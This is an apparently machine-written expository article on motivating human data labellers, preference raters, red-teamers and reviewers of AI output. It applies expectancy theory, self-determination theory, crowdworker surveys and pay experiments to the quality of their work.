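# Motivating human raters in AI oversight and data labelling

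## The raters, their work and the theories of motivation applied to it

People do much of the work of building and supervising artificial intelligence. They label the data that AI systems learn from, judge which of two chatbot answers is better, try to make a model misbehave before its release, and check decisions that a system has already made. A rater is anyone who labels data or judges AI output, whether a platform pays them by the item, a firm pays them by the hour or they volunteer. Most rating is repetitive, and whoever commissions it can seldom tell how closely a rater looked at a given item, so the quality of the work depends on the rater's motivation. Psychologists had several well-developed theories of motivation long before there was any AI output to rate, based mostly on research in workplaces and schools.

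### Four kinds of rating work

In data labelling, a rater attaches a category or measurement to a piece of data so that a system can learn the connection. For example, a rater may have to draw a box around every pedestrian in a photograph from a car's front camera. If three people are crossing in plain view and a fourth is half hidden behind a parked van, the rater can box the first three in seconds but has to look again to find the fourth, and nothing on the screen requires that. A driving system trained on many pictures in which such people are unmarked will tend to miss them too.

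Comparison work starts from a prompt and two answers. Suppose a user has asked whether it is safe to take ibuprofen alongside blood-pressure tablets. One answer is long, fluent and reassuring. The other is short and mentions that ibuprofen can blunt the effect of some of these drugs. The rater picks the better answer, and the developer collects a great many such choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. In the usual set-up the scores have to satisfy

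P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so that a large gap in score corresponds to near-unanimous preference and a gap of zero to a coin toss. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted preferences match the recorded ones. The developer then trains the chatbot itself, by trial and error, to write answers that score highly. In this way a few seconds of a rater's judgement can influence millions of answers that no rater ever sees.

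A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail or produce harmful output so that someone can fix the fault. For example, a red-teamer might test a bank's customer-service assistant that has instructions never to disclose another customer's details. They might pose as a worried relative, then as a bank employee, then hide the request in a translation exercise, and record whatever worked. There is no correct answer on file to check this work against. An empty report can mean that the assistant is robust or that the red-teamer gave up early, and a reader can't tell which from the report alone.

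Reviewers check the output of AI systems already in use. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that grades student tests. Each reviewer saw the student's answer, a sample solution and the points the AI awarded, and decided whether the points were right. Social-media moderators have far less time. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) that an automated system flags a post and a moderator then has seconds to assess how harmful it is.

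### Where careless work ends up

How much harm careless labels and comparisons do in training depends on the kind of carelessness. Suppose that careful raters would choose the better of two answers 90% of the time, and that three raters in ten click at random. The better answer then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of the comparisons. By the formula above, the gap in score between the two answers shrinks from about 2.2 to about 1.3. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but by a smaller margin than it should. A rater who saves time by always choosing the longer answer does more damage, because those errors all favour length. Collecting more data does not average them out, and the developer ends up training a chatbot to be long-winded.

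Careless review affects people later, when they receive a wrong grade or debt notice. It is also hard to spot from the records. The European Union document cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure is consistent with officers examining each case and usually agreeing with a good system, but also with officers examining nothing.

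### Taking the task, working at it and keeping on

"Motivation" covers several decisions, and a manager who confuses them is likely to choose the wrong remedy. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, divide it as most work psychologists do, into whether a worker chooses to make an effort, how much effort to make, and how long to sustain it. A rater first decides whether to accept a batch of 200 comparisons. She then decides how closely to read each one. This is her effort, meaning the attention and time she puts in rather than the skill she brings. Persistence is how long she keeps reading closely, over one afternoon or over several months.

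Raters' willingness to take on work, their effort and their persistence can vary separately. A generous rate per item attracts enough raters but may not make them read more carefully. A rater may read the first 40 of 200 items closely and barely read the rest. A shortage of raters is obvious, but detecting low effort requires measuring quality, and detecting fading persistence also requires recording the order in which each rater did the items.

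In that meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many earlier studies), measures of a worker's motivation at a particular time or for a particular task predicted performance better than measures of a general disposition to work hard. This favours attending to working conditions over searching for naturally diligent raters. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that ability mattered more than motivation for performance in training and on laboratory tasks, while the two mattered about equally on the job. An entry test is more like a training exercise than like weeks of labelling, so a project that admits raters on a test score has probably learned more about their ability than about how motivated they will be on the job.

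### Vroom's expectancy theory

The psychologist Victor Vroom published the best-known theory of work motivation in 1964. He treated motivation as a choice among possible actions, and proposed that people choose the one they expect to satisfy them most. The choice depends on three things. Expectancy is the belief that trying will lead to doing the task well. Instrumentality is the belief that doing the task well will lead to an outcome such as pay, promotion or praise. Valence is how much the person wants that outcome, and is negative for outcomes they want to avoid.

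Vroom called the resulting strength of motivation "force". In its shortest form,

F = Σ (E × I × V),

with the sum running over all the outcomes the person has in mind. *Assessing the predictive validity of expectancy theory for academic performance* gives the longer version, which has two steps. The value of reaching a goal *j*, such as a correct judgement, is the sum over its consequences *k* of instrumentality times valence, V_j = Σ_k (I_jk × V_k). The force behind a behaviour *i*, such as reading both answers to the end, is the sum over goals of expectancy times that value, F_i = Σ_j (E_ij × V_j). The subscript *i* matters because the theory compares the behaviours open to one person. Vroom did not mean it to rank people by how motivated they are, though most of the researchers who tested it used it to compare people.

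A retired pharmacist comparing the two ibuprofen answers, for example, will choose correctly 90% of the time if she reads both carefully and 55% of the time if she skims. She badly wants a place on a better-paid specialist project, and its valence is 10 on an arbitrary scale. But nobody checks her choices, so being right barely improves her chance of getting the place, and instrumentality is 0.02. She is certain to bear the time and trouble of the work, which count against it by 1 on the same scale if she reads carefully and 0.2 if she skims. She receives the fee for the item either way, so it drops out of the comparison.

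| What she does | Chance of a correct choice | Force when nobody checks (I = 0.02) | Force when accuracy decides who gets the place (I = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 0.90 | 0.18 − 1 = −0.82 | 7.2 − 1 = 6.2 |
| Skims | 0.55 | 0.11 − 0.2 = −0.09 | 4.4 − 0.2 = 4.2 |

Without checks, she skims, although she is able to read carefully, wants the reward and would show no problem in an interview. Training her until she never errs raises the force behind careful reading only from −0.82 to −0.80. Doubling the valence (attraction) of the specialist project also leaves her skimming. With instrumentality at 0.02, that valence would have to exceed 114, more than eleven times its present level, before she chose careful reading over skimming. Raising instrumentality to 0.8 is enough by itself. The numbers are invented to illustrate a pattern in which improving the other factors has little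 effect when one is close to zero.

Few people make these calculations before clicking, and a standing objection to expectancy theory is that it assumes they do, and that they consider every option and consequence. *Assessing the predictive validity of expectancy theory for academic performance* acknowledges that this assumption often fails and that people probably use simpler versions of the calculation. In its sample of 123 undergraduates, the full model predicted how hard students studied but not their grades, while a version without instrumentality predicted both.

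### Expectancy-value theory

Vroom's formula uses a single term, valence, for everything a person might want. Jacquelynne Eccles, Allan Wigfield and their colleagues, who from the 1980s onward studied why schoolchildren choose some subjects and drop others, divided that term into parts. Their expectancy-value theory keeps expectancy, a person's confidence of doing well at a task, and adds the task's value to that person. Three things raise that value: interest (enjoyment of the task), usefulness (what the task contributes to other goals, including pay) and personal importance (how far doing it well matters to the person's idea of who they are). Cost, which covers the effort, the alternatives given up and the emotional strain, lowers it. In 2020 Eccles and Wigfield renamed the theory *situated* expectancy-value theory, to stress how much expectancies and values depend on the person's circumstances.

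A red-teamer may enjoy looking for weaknesses, want experience for a career in computer security and see herself as someone who protects others. She also spends her afternoons getting a model to write abuse. If her manager asks only whether she finds the work worthwhile, she will say yes, and may well keep saying so until shortly before she resigns. Managers should therefore ask separately about cost, meaning the burdens of the work, which researchers long studied less than the other components of expectancy-value theory.

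The division also changes the prediction for the pharmacist. With nobody checking, careful reading is of little use to her, but its interest and importance remain. If she cannot bear to pass bad advice about medicines, she will read both answers to the end. Vroom's theory can account for this by including "having done right by the patient" as an outcome with an instrumentality of 1. Eccles and Wigfield add a reason to ask in advance whether the work matters to the rater. Their theory also suggests that when checking is impossible, a manager can give the item to someone to whom it matters.

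### Whether the factors multiply or add

Vroom's formula multiplies its factors, so if any one of them is zero, motivation is zero. If the factors added instead, more of one could make up for a lack of another, and a well-funded project could pay raters generously, skip checking their work and still expect them to take care. Whether the factors multiply or add could therefore affect how a good deal of money is spent.

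Van Eerde and Thierry (1996), in *Vroom's expectancy models and work-related criteria*, pooled correlations from 77 studies between the components of Vroom's theory and five outcomes: performance, effort, intention, preference and choice. The average correlations were somewhat lower than earlier reviewers had reported. Van Eerde and Thierry later wrote that models multiplying the components together had average correlations no different from those for valence, instrumentality or expectancy alone, and that the choice of outcome mattered more than the choice of formula. The theory predicts what people say they want or intend better than what they do. A textbook passage in Perlego's *Expectancy theory* adds, from the same meta-analysis, that motivational force was more closely related to effort than to job performance. This is reasonable, since performance also depends on skill and available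 tools.

Other evidence also favours addition. *Assessing the predictive validity of expectancy theory for academic performance* reports that research on how individuals weigh the components found that an additive rule described most participants better than a multiplicative one. In educational psychology, the product of expectancy and value had largely fallen out of use by 2012, when Trautwein, Marsh and colleagues described the two as additive predictors in the modern theory in *Probing for the multiplicative term in modern expectancy–value theory*.

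However, Nagengast and colleagues, in *Who Took the “×” out of Expectancy-Value Theory?*, analysed survey data on 398,750 fifteen-year-olds in 57 countries and found that the product of expectancy and value had a positive effect, beyond their separate effects, on engagement in science activities and plans for a scientific career. They measured value as enjoyment of science, though, which is quite different from the value of a bonus. In an experiment closer to paid work, *An Experimental Test of an Expectancy Theory Hypothesis*, Rauschenberger varied all three of Vroom's factors, using feedback on a test to shift expectancy, a piece rate or a salary to shift instrumentality, and higher or lower pay to shift valence. None of the factors, alone or in combination, affected how well people did the task, but the product of all three did affect their willingness to do it again. This is a single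 thesis that used small sums of money, but it suggests that a factor can influence whether people return to a task without influencing how well they do it.

The pooled correlations are weaker evidence for adding the factors than they appear to be. In most jobs few people have any factor near zero, and in the middle range a sum and a product rise and fall together, so a survey can hardly distinguish them. Rating scales that run from 1 to 7 also have no true zero. A rater whose work goes unchecked does have a factor near zero, which is where the two rules disagree. Logic favours the product in that case, because a reward that does not depend on accuracy gives nobody a reason to be accurate. The meta-analysis does discredit the formula's precision. A manager can use the formula to look for a factor that is close to zero, but it is too imprecise for scoring and ranking individual raters.

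Many textbooks teach that performance is ability multiplied by motivation, which is a separate claim from Vroom's formula for motivation itself. Van Iddekinge and colleagues tested the textbook claim on data from up to 55 samples and about 11,000 people. The separate effects of ability and motivation accounted for about 91% of the explained variance in job performance, and their interaction for about 9%. Skill and effort can partly substitute for each other, so a skilled rater who is making little effort may still do some useful work.

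### Needs and the design of the job

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, in which adding a reward that a rater wants can lower motivation. In expectancy theories, such a reward can never lower the motivational force. Self-determination theory starts from three psychological needs: autonomy (the sense of acting by one's own choice), competence (the sense of doing something well) and relatedness (the sense of connection to other people). As Faas and colleagues summarise the theory, people whose work meets these needs are more likely to have intrinsic motivation, which means doing a task because it is satisfying in itself. Extrinsic motivation comes from a separate outcome such as pay.

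Vroom's expectancy theory and self-determination theory can make different predictions about the same project. Suppose two projects offer the same bonus, the same checks and the same chance of success. Raters on one can dispute a guideline and choose the order in which they work, while software on the other logs raters' mouse movements and docks them for pauses. If the outcomes are equal, expectancy theory predicts equal effort. Self-determination theory predicts that the monitored raters will work less willingly and persist less once the bonus ends, because they experience the reward as a means of control. Psychologists call the weakening of intrinsic motivation by pay or supervision crowding out. Expectancy theory can account for this by treating surveillance as another outcome, with negative valence, but it predicts nothing if any outcome can be added afterwards. Managers can use the needs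 in self-determination theory to identify beforehand which changes to be wary of.

They don't specify what a job that meets them looks like. Research on work design, the arrangement of a job's tasks, responsibilities, relationships and feedback, addresses that question. Parker and Knight's *The SMART model of work design* sorts the features of a job that matter into five categories. The first two columns below give the scheme and the third applies it to rating.

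| Category | What falls under it | For a rater, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of tasks and skills; information to process; problems to solve | Some hard comparisons among the routine ones |
| Mastery | Feedback from the job and from others; a clear role | Learning whether a disputed judgement was right |
| Autonomous | Say over decisions, timing and methods | Choosing when to stop and how to work through a batch |
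| Relational | Social support; significance of the task; contact with those who benefit | Other raters to consult, and knowing what the labels are for |
| Tolerable | Low overload; little conflict between roles or between work and home | A quota that leaves time to read |

SMART is a shorter synthesis of two older models. *Design Work to Prevent Burnout*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts that Richard Hackman and a colleague identified five motivating characteristics of jobs in 1976, but their model omitted demands such as workload that drive burnout. The job demands–resources model of 2001 included demands, and its list of resources later grew past thirty.

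The SMART model of work design predicts differences where expectancy theories would predict none. If two raters have the same pay, checks and skill, the one who never learns what happens to her judgements should lose interest sooner than the one who does. The model's fifth category, tolerable demands, separates strain from lack of will. An impossible quota will wear out even a rater who is confident, well rewarded and keen. Expectancy-value theory includes this strain under cost, as part of how a rater personally weighs the task, while SMART treats it as a property of the job that the employer can change. Parker and Knight tested whether job characteristics group into these five categories. Their results support the grouping but do not establish that redesigning a labelling job makes the labels more accurate.

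### Motivation as a condition of oversight

Motivation also appears, under another name, in work on the supervision of AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, examines what "effectively" means. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and sets out four conditions. The overseer must have *causal power*, the means to change what the system does or what follows from it. She must have *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would avert it. She needs *self-control*, the capacity to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to concentrate on the job. She must also have *fitting intentions*, which means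 she has to want to reduce the risk.

For the reviewer of AI-graded tests, this means that she can change a mark, understands the sample solution, is alert enough to read the hundredth script, and cares whether the student got the right mark, which is the condition of fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough to make someone morally responsible. An employer can therefore put a reviewer in a position where she rightly takes the blame for an error, yet still not have effective oversight, because nothing in the arrangement makes her want to find errors.

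Sterz and colleagues list motivation as a help to self-control and epistemic access as well as to fitting intentions, since a motivated overseer concentrates for longer and keeps seeking information. Motivation does not help with the fourth condition, causal power. If an organisation routinely ignores its reviewers' corrections, no bonus will make those reviewers effective. In Vroom's terms their expectancy is zero, because no amount of effort produces a corrected decision. Accountability can make a reviewer more attentive if she has to justify her decisions, but it can also discourage her from overruling the system if she has to file a report only when she does so. The four conditions come from conceptual argument, and Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree without saying how much is enough.

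The European Data Protection Supervisor adopted the conditions in 2025, but its document lists the belief that human operators will have fitting intentions among the flawed assumptions about oversight. Its main example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that between 2016 and 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could in principle overrule them. Many passed them on without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. In Vroom's terms, these employees were motivated to pass on more notices because their employer rewarded volume.

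The Supervisor concludes that deadlines, budgets and profit targets shape intentions as much as personal values do, and asks organisations to provide clear roles, ethical training and a voice for the people the decisions affect. This view is based partly on a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, which ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The researchers did not find that participants followed the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, employees tended to side with the company, even when nobody had stated those interests.

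## How raters' reasons to work differ from students' reasons to learn

Expectancy-value theory and many of the experiments on getting people to care about dull work come from research on students. Raters resemble students in that both face long runs of tasks that someone else chose and can finish them without paying much attention. But a student who does forty algebra problems keeps the skill he gains, while a rater who does forty comparisons hands her judgements to a company that may never contact her again.

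### Expectancy, value and cost

Students usually find out how they did, so a student whose mark goes up after an extra evening of revision has reason to believe that effort improves her results. Many raters get no mark, which leaves them little basis for this belief, known as expectancy.

Some rating tasks have no agreed right answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter of condolence, and 60% of careful readers would prefer the first of two drafts. If the project counts the majority's choice as correct, raters who read both drafts closely will be right 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for raters who click at random. A rater who notices this will conclude that care hardly affects her score, even though the developer wants her considered opinion.

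Raters tend to lose interest faster than students do. A teacher moves the class on once most students have mastered a topic, but a rater who masters a type of item is often given more of it because she is good at it.

Students' and raters' reasons differ most in how the work is useful to them. A student might benefit later from what she learns in many ways, while a rater benefits mainly from the pay. Some raters do gain more. In *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers*, Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2017) asked people why they did small paid tasks online, and one answered that it improved their English.

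Personal importance is also a weaker motive for most raters, because hardly anyone they know sees the result. Posch and colleagues note that customers and workers on crowdwork platforms are often anonymous to each other, their relationship may last only a few minutes, and communication often consists of one-way written instructions. A student, by contrast, has the same teacher all year, and her marks count when she later applies for jobs.

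A rater on a piece rate also earns less when she takes more care. At 10 cents a comparison, she earns $18 an hour if she spends 20 seconds on each and $6 an hour if she spends a minute. A student who reads slowly gives up part of her evening but loses no income, and her mark may improve.

Students generally can't leave when they are bored, so their boredom shows in poor work, whereas a bored rater can close the browser. Raters who are still working after a month have found some reason to stay, and a survey of current raters will miss the reasons of everyone who left.

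### Writing about usefulness and purpose

The best-known classroom experiment on usefulness is reported in *Promoting Interest and Performance in High School Science Classes* (Hulleman and Harackiewicz, 2009). According to *Making science topics relevant to students’ lives increases interest and performance* (Glessmer, 2014), Hulleman and Harackiewicz randomly assigned 262 high-school students with seven science teachers to one of two writing exercises, which the students repeated from time to time over a semester. Some students summarised what they had been taught, while the others wrote about how the material was useful in their own lives. Both groups wrote about the same lessons, so any difference between them should come from thinking about usefulness rather than from extra revision.

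Writing about the usefulness of what they were learning raised interest in science and course grades among students who had expected to do badly. HMH's *does this matter to me*, an article from a schoolbook publisher, puts these students' gain at nearly two-thirds of a letter grade, which is large for a few short essays. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one replication, published by Hulleman and other colleagues in 2017, and records its outcome as mixed. The exercise again worked best for students at risk of doing poorly. The effect may also last in some settings. According to *Student-Generated Connections to Chemistry Content to Enhance Interest in Introductory Chemistry*, Asher and colleagues found in 2023 that chemistry students who had written about personal relevance were 4% more likely to be majoring in science or engineering two and a half years later.

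The exercise depends on the writer having something true to say. A student who plans to be a nurse can connect a lesson on osmosis with intravenous fluids, which also gives her a reason to learn the next lesson. Over a semester, these reasons lead her to study, and what she learns is reflected in her grade. A rater who wrote about how drawing boxes round pedestrians was useful in her own life might find only that it helps pay the rent. Her work doesn't build a skill from one item to the next, and she often gets no grade that would show her progress. Her low expectancy may also have a different cause. A student who expects to fail science may be underestimating herself, and writing an essay can help her to try. The rater of condolence letters is right that trying won't raise her score, and writing about usefulness would not change that.

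Yeager, Henderson and colleagues (2014) suggested in *Boring but Important* that students will put up with tedious schoolwork if they see it as preparation for doing good in the world, which they called a self-transcendent purpose for learning. They ran four studies with more than 2,000 adolescents and young adults. In one, high-school students spent a single session reading about and writing down reasons for learning that went beyond their own benefit, and their science and mathematics grades improved over the following months relative to a comparison group. In two short experiments with undergraduates, a similar exercise led students to work more thoroughly through dull revision questions and to stick with a task that grew more boring. Purely self-interested reasons, such as wanting an enjoyable career, did not produce these benefits consistently.

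Purpose looks more promising than usefulness as a way to motivate raters, since their work is already meant to help other people. But Yeager's students were preparing to do something themselves. A student who learned statistics to study disease would later decide how to use it. A rater's contribution ends when she submits the item, and someone else decides whether the labels go into a system for reading X-rays or one for targeting advertisements. Her employer can tell her which, and experimenters have tried telling raters, but she has to take the answer on trust. She is also paid for each item whether or not she believes in the purpose. The students were not paid, so their results don't show how much a purpose adds when people are already working for pay.

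### Tests that do not count

In education, the closest match to a rater is a student taking a test that doesn't affect her marks. Governments use such tests to compare schools or countries. The student gains nothing by doing well, often never sees her score, and produces data for somebody else. A rater whose work nobody checks is in roughly the same position.

Researchers who run these tests have a way of spotting students who have stopped trying. Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, used the time that a computer records between showing a question and receiving the answer. For each question they set a threshold, a time too short for a student to have read the question and thought about it. They counted any answer below the threshold as a rapid guess. A student's effort score is then the share of questions on which she took at least the threshold time,

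RTE = (number of answers at or above the threshold) / (number of questions).

A student who guesses rapidly on 9 of 60 questions scores 51/60, or 0.85. The method can be checked, because guesses should be right only as often as chance predicts, which is 25% of the time with four options. Wise and Kong found that rapid answers were right at about that rate, while slower answers were right much more often.

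Rapid guessing makes students look less able than they are. If a student could answer 80% of the questions but guesses rapidly on a fifth of them, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, her expected score is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 25% = 69%. Wise and DeMars (2005), in *Low Examinee Effort in Low-Stakes Assessment*, pooled a dozen studies and found that motivated students scored on average 0.59 of a standard deviation above less motivated ones. That gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 72nd. Part of the gap could be because better students are also more motivated.

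Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, separated effort from ability by offering some students money for correct answers just before a short mathematics test. It was too late to learn anything, so a higher score could only come from trying harder. Scores rose among American students but not among students in Shanghai, presumably because the Shanghai students were already trying. A capable person can therefore score low for lack of motivation, and the number who do can differ a good deal between two groups taking the same test.

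The same must be true of raters, but response times are less trustworthy for them. A student taking a test that doesn't count has no reason to disguise a guess, but a rater who could lose work for answering too fast can wait twenty seconds and then click. Experienced raters may also be quick because they know what to look for. Time thresholds catch only the most obvious cases, such as a choice between two 300-word answers made in three seconds, and miss inattentive raters who take long enough to answer.

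### What raters say about their motives

Posch and colleagues first tested two questionnaires about work motives on American crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform. Both questionnaires were written for ordinary employees, and neither worked well across the full range of motives. For instance, a question about job security grouped with questions about personal goals instead of those about pay. These results give little reason to expect questionnaires written for students to work better.

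Posch and colleagues then built their own questionnaire, the Multidimensional Crowdworker Motivation Scale. It has 18 statements, three for each of six dimensions from self-determination theory, and people rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely") as a reason for putting effort into the work. In late 2016 they collected 900 responses from each of ten countries, including the United States, Germany, India, the Philippines and Venezuela, and paid 10 cents per response. They could also observe effort directly, from how long each person took and how much they wrote when asked for five reasons for doing the work.

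| Dimension | What it means | Average score (1–7) | Correlation with time taken | Correlation with amount written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Working for pay | 5.99 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Intrinsic | Enjoying the tasks | 5.62 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Identified | The work serves personal goals | 4.27 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Social | Other people expect it | 2.29 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Introjected | Avoiding guilt, or feeling worthwhile | 2.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
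| Amotivation | Seeing no point in it | 1.82 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

Pay was the strongest motive in every country, with enjoyment a close second. People who cared more about the money also tended to enjoy the tasks slightly more (a correlation of about 0.3), so a manager who sorts raters into those who work for money and those who work for interest will put many of them in the wrong group. Countries differed most in how much personal goals motivated people, with averages of 3.5 in the United States and Germany and almost 5 in Venezuela. Posch and colleagues suggest that people in richer countries may have better ways of reaching the same goals.

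These averages exclude 35% of the 9,000 responses, from 20% in the United States to 55% in Indonesia. Posch and colleagues screened them out with four attention checks: three instructions to pick a particular number and one question asking whether the person was paying attention. Someone clicking at random would pass all four less than once in a thousand tries. Some of the people excluded may have struggled with English, the only language offered. But many were probably not reading the questions, and a manager would most like to know what motivates those people.

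For *'Neither work nor leisure'*, Muldoon and Apostolidis (2023) surveyed 1,189 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom through Prolific, Clickworker and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and interviewed 17 from the first two platforms. Although 95% earned less than the minimum wage, 59% were satisfied or very satisfied. Only 13% relied on the work as their main income, and those who did were less satisfied.

Most of the 17 people interviewed did not consider the tasks real work. One compared them to picking up the phone and going on Facebook. An engineer with a well-paid job did them to learn how companies market things like glasses. People liked being able to stop and start, and several used the tasks to wind down in the evening or fill what they considered dead time. Muldoon and Apostolidis conclude that workers put up with low pay partly because they don't judge these tasks by the standards they apply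 to a job.

The freedom that attracts raters makes them easier to recruit, but it also lets them work without concentrating. One interviewee remarked that "when you're watching football, you can do two things at once." Divided attention may be harmless in a survey about shopping habits, but it is a problem when a rater has to compare two answers about medicines. The findings are also weighted towards surveys, which make up most of the work on Prolific. People can't be wrong about their own opinion of a brand of coffee, and they may enjoy being asked for it more than they would enjoy labelling photographs.

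### What contributors choose and how accurately they work

People asked about their motives tend to give respectable ones. Posch and colleagues describe a study by Antin and Shaw that measured this with a list experiment. Some participants see a list of reasons and report only how many apply to them, while others see the same list with one reason added. The difference between the two average counts shows how common the added reason is, without anyone admitting to it. Compared with these estimates, American workers asked directly overstated all four reasons tested (killing time, extra money, fun and a sense of purpose). Indian workers overstated purpose but understated fun and killing time. A manager who asks raters whether the work feels meaningful should therefore expect too many to say yes.

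Researchers can avoid some of this by having people choose between tasks. *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) did this on Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. In spring 2023, 115 paid workers recruited from Prolific were asked to add missing professors, while 2,723 ordinary visitors used the site without pay. Anyone on the site could take a survey for a one-in-four chance of a $25 gift card, and 121 people gave usable answers.

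Each participant chose 20 times between two imaginary tasks. The tasks varied in eight features, including hourly pay ($0 to $16), length, difficulty, who was asking, and whether the task looked interesting or might help others. Wallace and colleagues used the choices to calculate a score, or utility, for every level of every feature. The gap between a feature's highest and lowest utility shows how much that feature affects people's choices, and the ratio of two gaps shows how much of one feature people would trade for another. For unpaid contributors, cutting a task from 30 minutes to 15 added 4.5 points of utility, and raising pay from $8 to $12 an hour added 3.8. The shorter task was worth (4.5 / 3.8) × $4 = $4.74 an hour to them. For paid workers, the same reduction was worth $3.35 an hour.

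Pay mattered most to paid workers, while unpaid contributors cared most about how they perceived the task, such as whether it looked interesting, ethical or helpful. Paid workers would have given up at most $3.23 of a $16 hourly wage to do a task that looked interesting instead of boring, and unpaid contributors would have given up all $16. The second figure is less trustworthy because volunteers lose nothing by turning down imaginary money.

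Wallace and colleagues checked the edits on Drafty by hand, so they could compare what people said they preferred with what they did. Unpaid contributors were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on facts that were hard to find and 1.5 times as accurate on those that needed expertise. This does not show that volunteering makes people careful, because the volunteers had other advantages. They rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5, against 2.4 to 2.9 for the paid groups. They could also correct whichever entry they knew about, while each paid worker had to find six facts about a new professor.

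The paid workers who earned $8, $12 and $16 an hour were accurate 79%, 76% and 73% of the time, but these differences were not statistically significant. Workers chose which offer to accept, and those who accepted $8 reported knowing the most about the subject, so the comparison doesn't show how higher pay affects accuracy.

In the Wallace experiment, people whose edits were all correct, paid or unpaid, gave less weight to pay than other contributors did and more to interest and helping others. That fits Posch's results, in which enjoyment and personal goals were associated with longer and fuller answers, while pay had almost no association with either. But the groups in the experiment were small. Among paid workers with perfect accuracy, the model predicts that 19% would choose a certain half-hour task over their ideal one at $12 an hour, and only 7% would at $16. Hardly anyone would refuse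 a task because it paid more, so differences of this size are probably noise.

Raters' reported motives therefore explain why they turn up better than they predict how well they will work. Even the strongest correlation in the table, 0.18, accounts for about 3% of the variation in time taken. The true link between motive and effort may be stronger, since time is a rough measure of effort and Posch and colleagues had already removed the least attentive people. Pay is also bound to look weak in such figures, even though most raters would presumably leave without it. Nearly everyone rated it close to 6, and a motive that everyone shares cannot explain why some take more care than others.

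### Which findings to carry over

Response-time thresholds can be used for raters with little change, because they depend on how fast people can read, whatever their reasons for reading. A project should set them for each item according to its length and use them only to catch obvious guessing. The finding that low effort can look like low ability also applies to raters. Before dropping a rater for poor accuracy, a manager could give her a short batch with a clear reason to be accurate, as Gneezy and colleagues did using money. If her accuracy jumps, she already had the skill and doesn't need more training.

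The writing exercises need to be tested in new experiments with raters. The finding that usefulness helps people with low expectations is the riskiest to apply to raters, because their low expectations may be accurate if the project gives no feedback. Usefulness is most likely to motivate raters whose work serves their personal goals, such as improving their English or moving into technical work. Posch's figures suggest that such raters are more common in Venezuela and India than in the United States.

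A fair test could use the school design. Half the raters, chosen at random, would write every few weeks about what the work does for them or for other people, and the rest would summarise the labelling guidelines. Both groups would get the same pay and feedback. The project would compare their accuracy on items with known answers over several months, including raters who left.

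## Setting the level and form of pay

Raters work mainly for money, but if they are paid the same regardless of quality, they have no financial reason to do the work well. Project managers have to decide how much to pay, whether to pay by the item or by the hour, and whether to add performance-based pay, which depends on the measured quality of the work.

### How much to pay

Higher pay gets more work done but may not improve its quality. Mason and Watts tested this in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009). According to The Penn Gazette, they built a website modelled on Amazon's crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk, with tasks that used images from traffic cameras. People received a fixed sum for each task and could choose to do more. Those paid more per task completed more tasks but did not do them any better.

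Each further increase in pay also buys less additional work. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) gave 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers a deliberately dull job, which was to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Everyone received $1, and about 550 people worked under each of 18 sets of terms. People who also earned 1 cent per 100 points, or 15 to 25 cents in all, scored 33% more than people who earned nothing extra. Ten times that rate raised scores by only another 7%. The task can't be done carelessly, so these figures measure only the quantity of work.

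Other experiments found that extra money can improve quality too. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015), 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words to which the researchers had added 20 spelling mistakes. All accepted the job for 50 cents. Workers who then learned that they would receive another $1, regardless of how many mistakes they found, found 1.3 more on average than workers who were told nothing about a bonus.

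Gratitude for a pleasant surprise might explain this, so Ho and colleagues tested that explanation on a different task, in which workers judged whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Workers who knew from the start that they would get $1.50 did about as well as workers who accepted 50 cents and then learned of an extra $1. Both groups did better than workers who received only 50 cents. An earlier experiment by Gilchrist and colleagues did find that surprise helps. People hired at $3 an hour and then raised to $4 outperformed people hired at $4. Those jobs lasted three hours, though, while Ho's took about nine minutes. DellaVigna and Pope also tried an unconditional gift of 40 cents, which had only a small effect.

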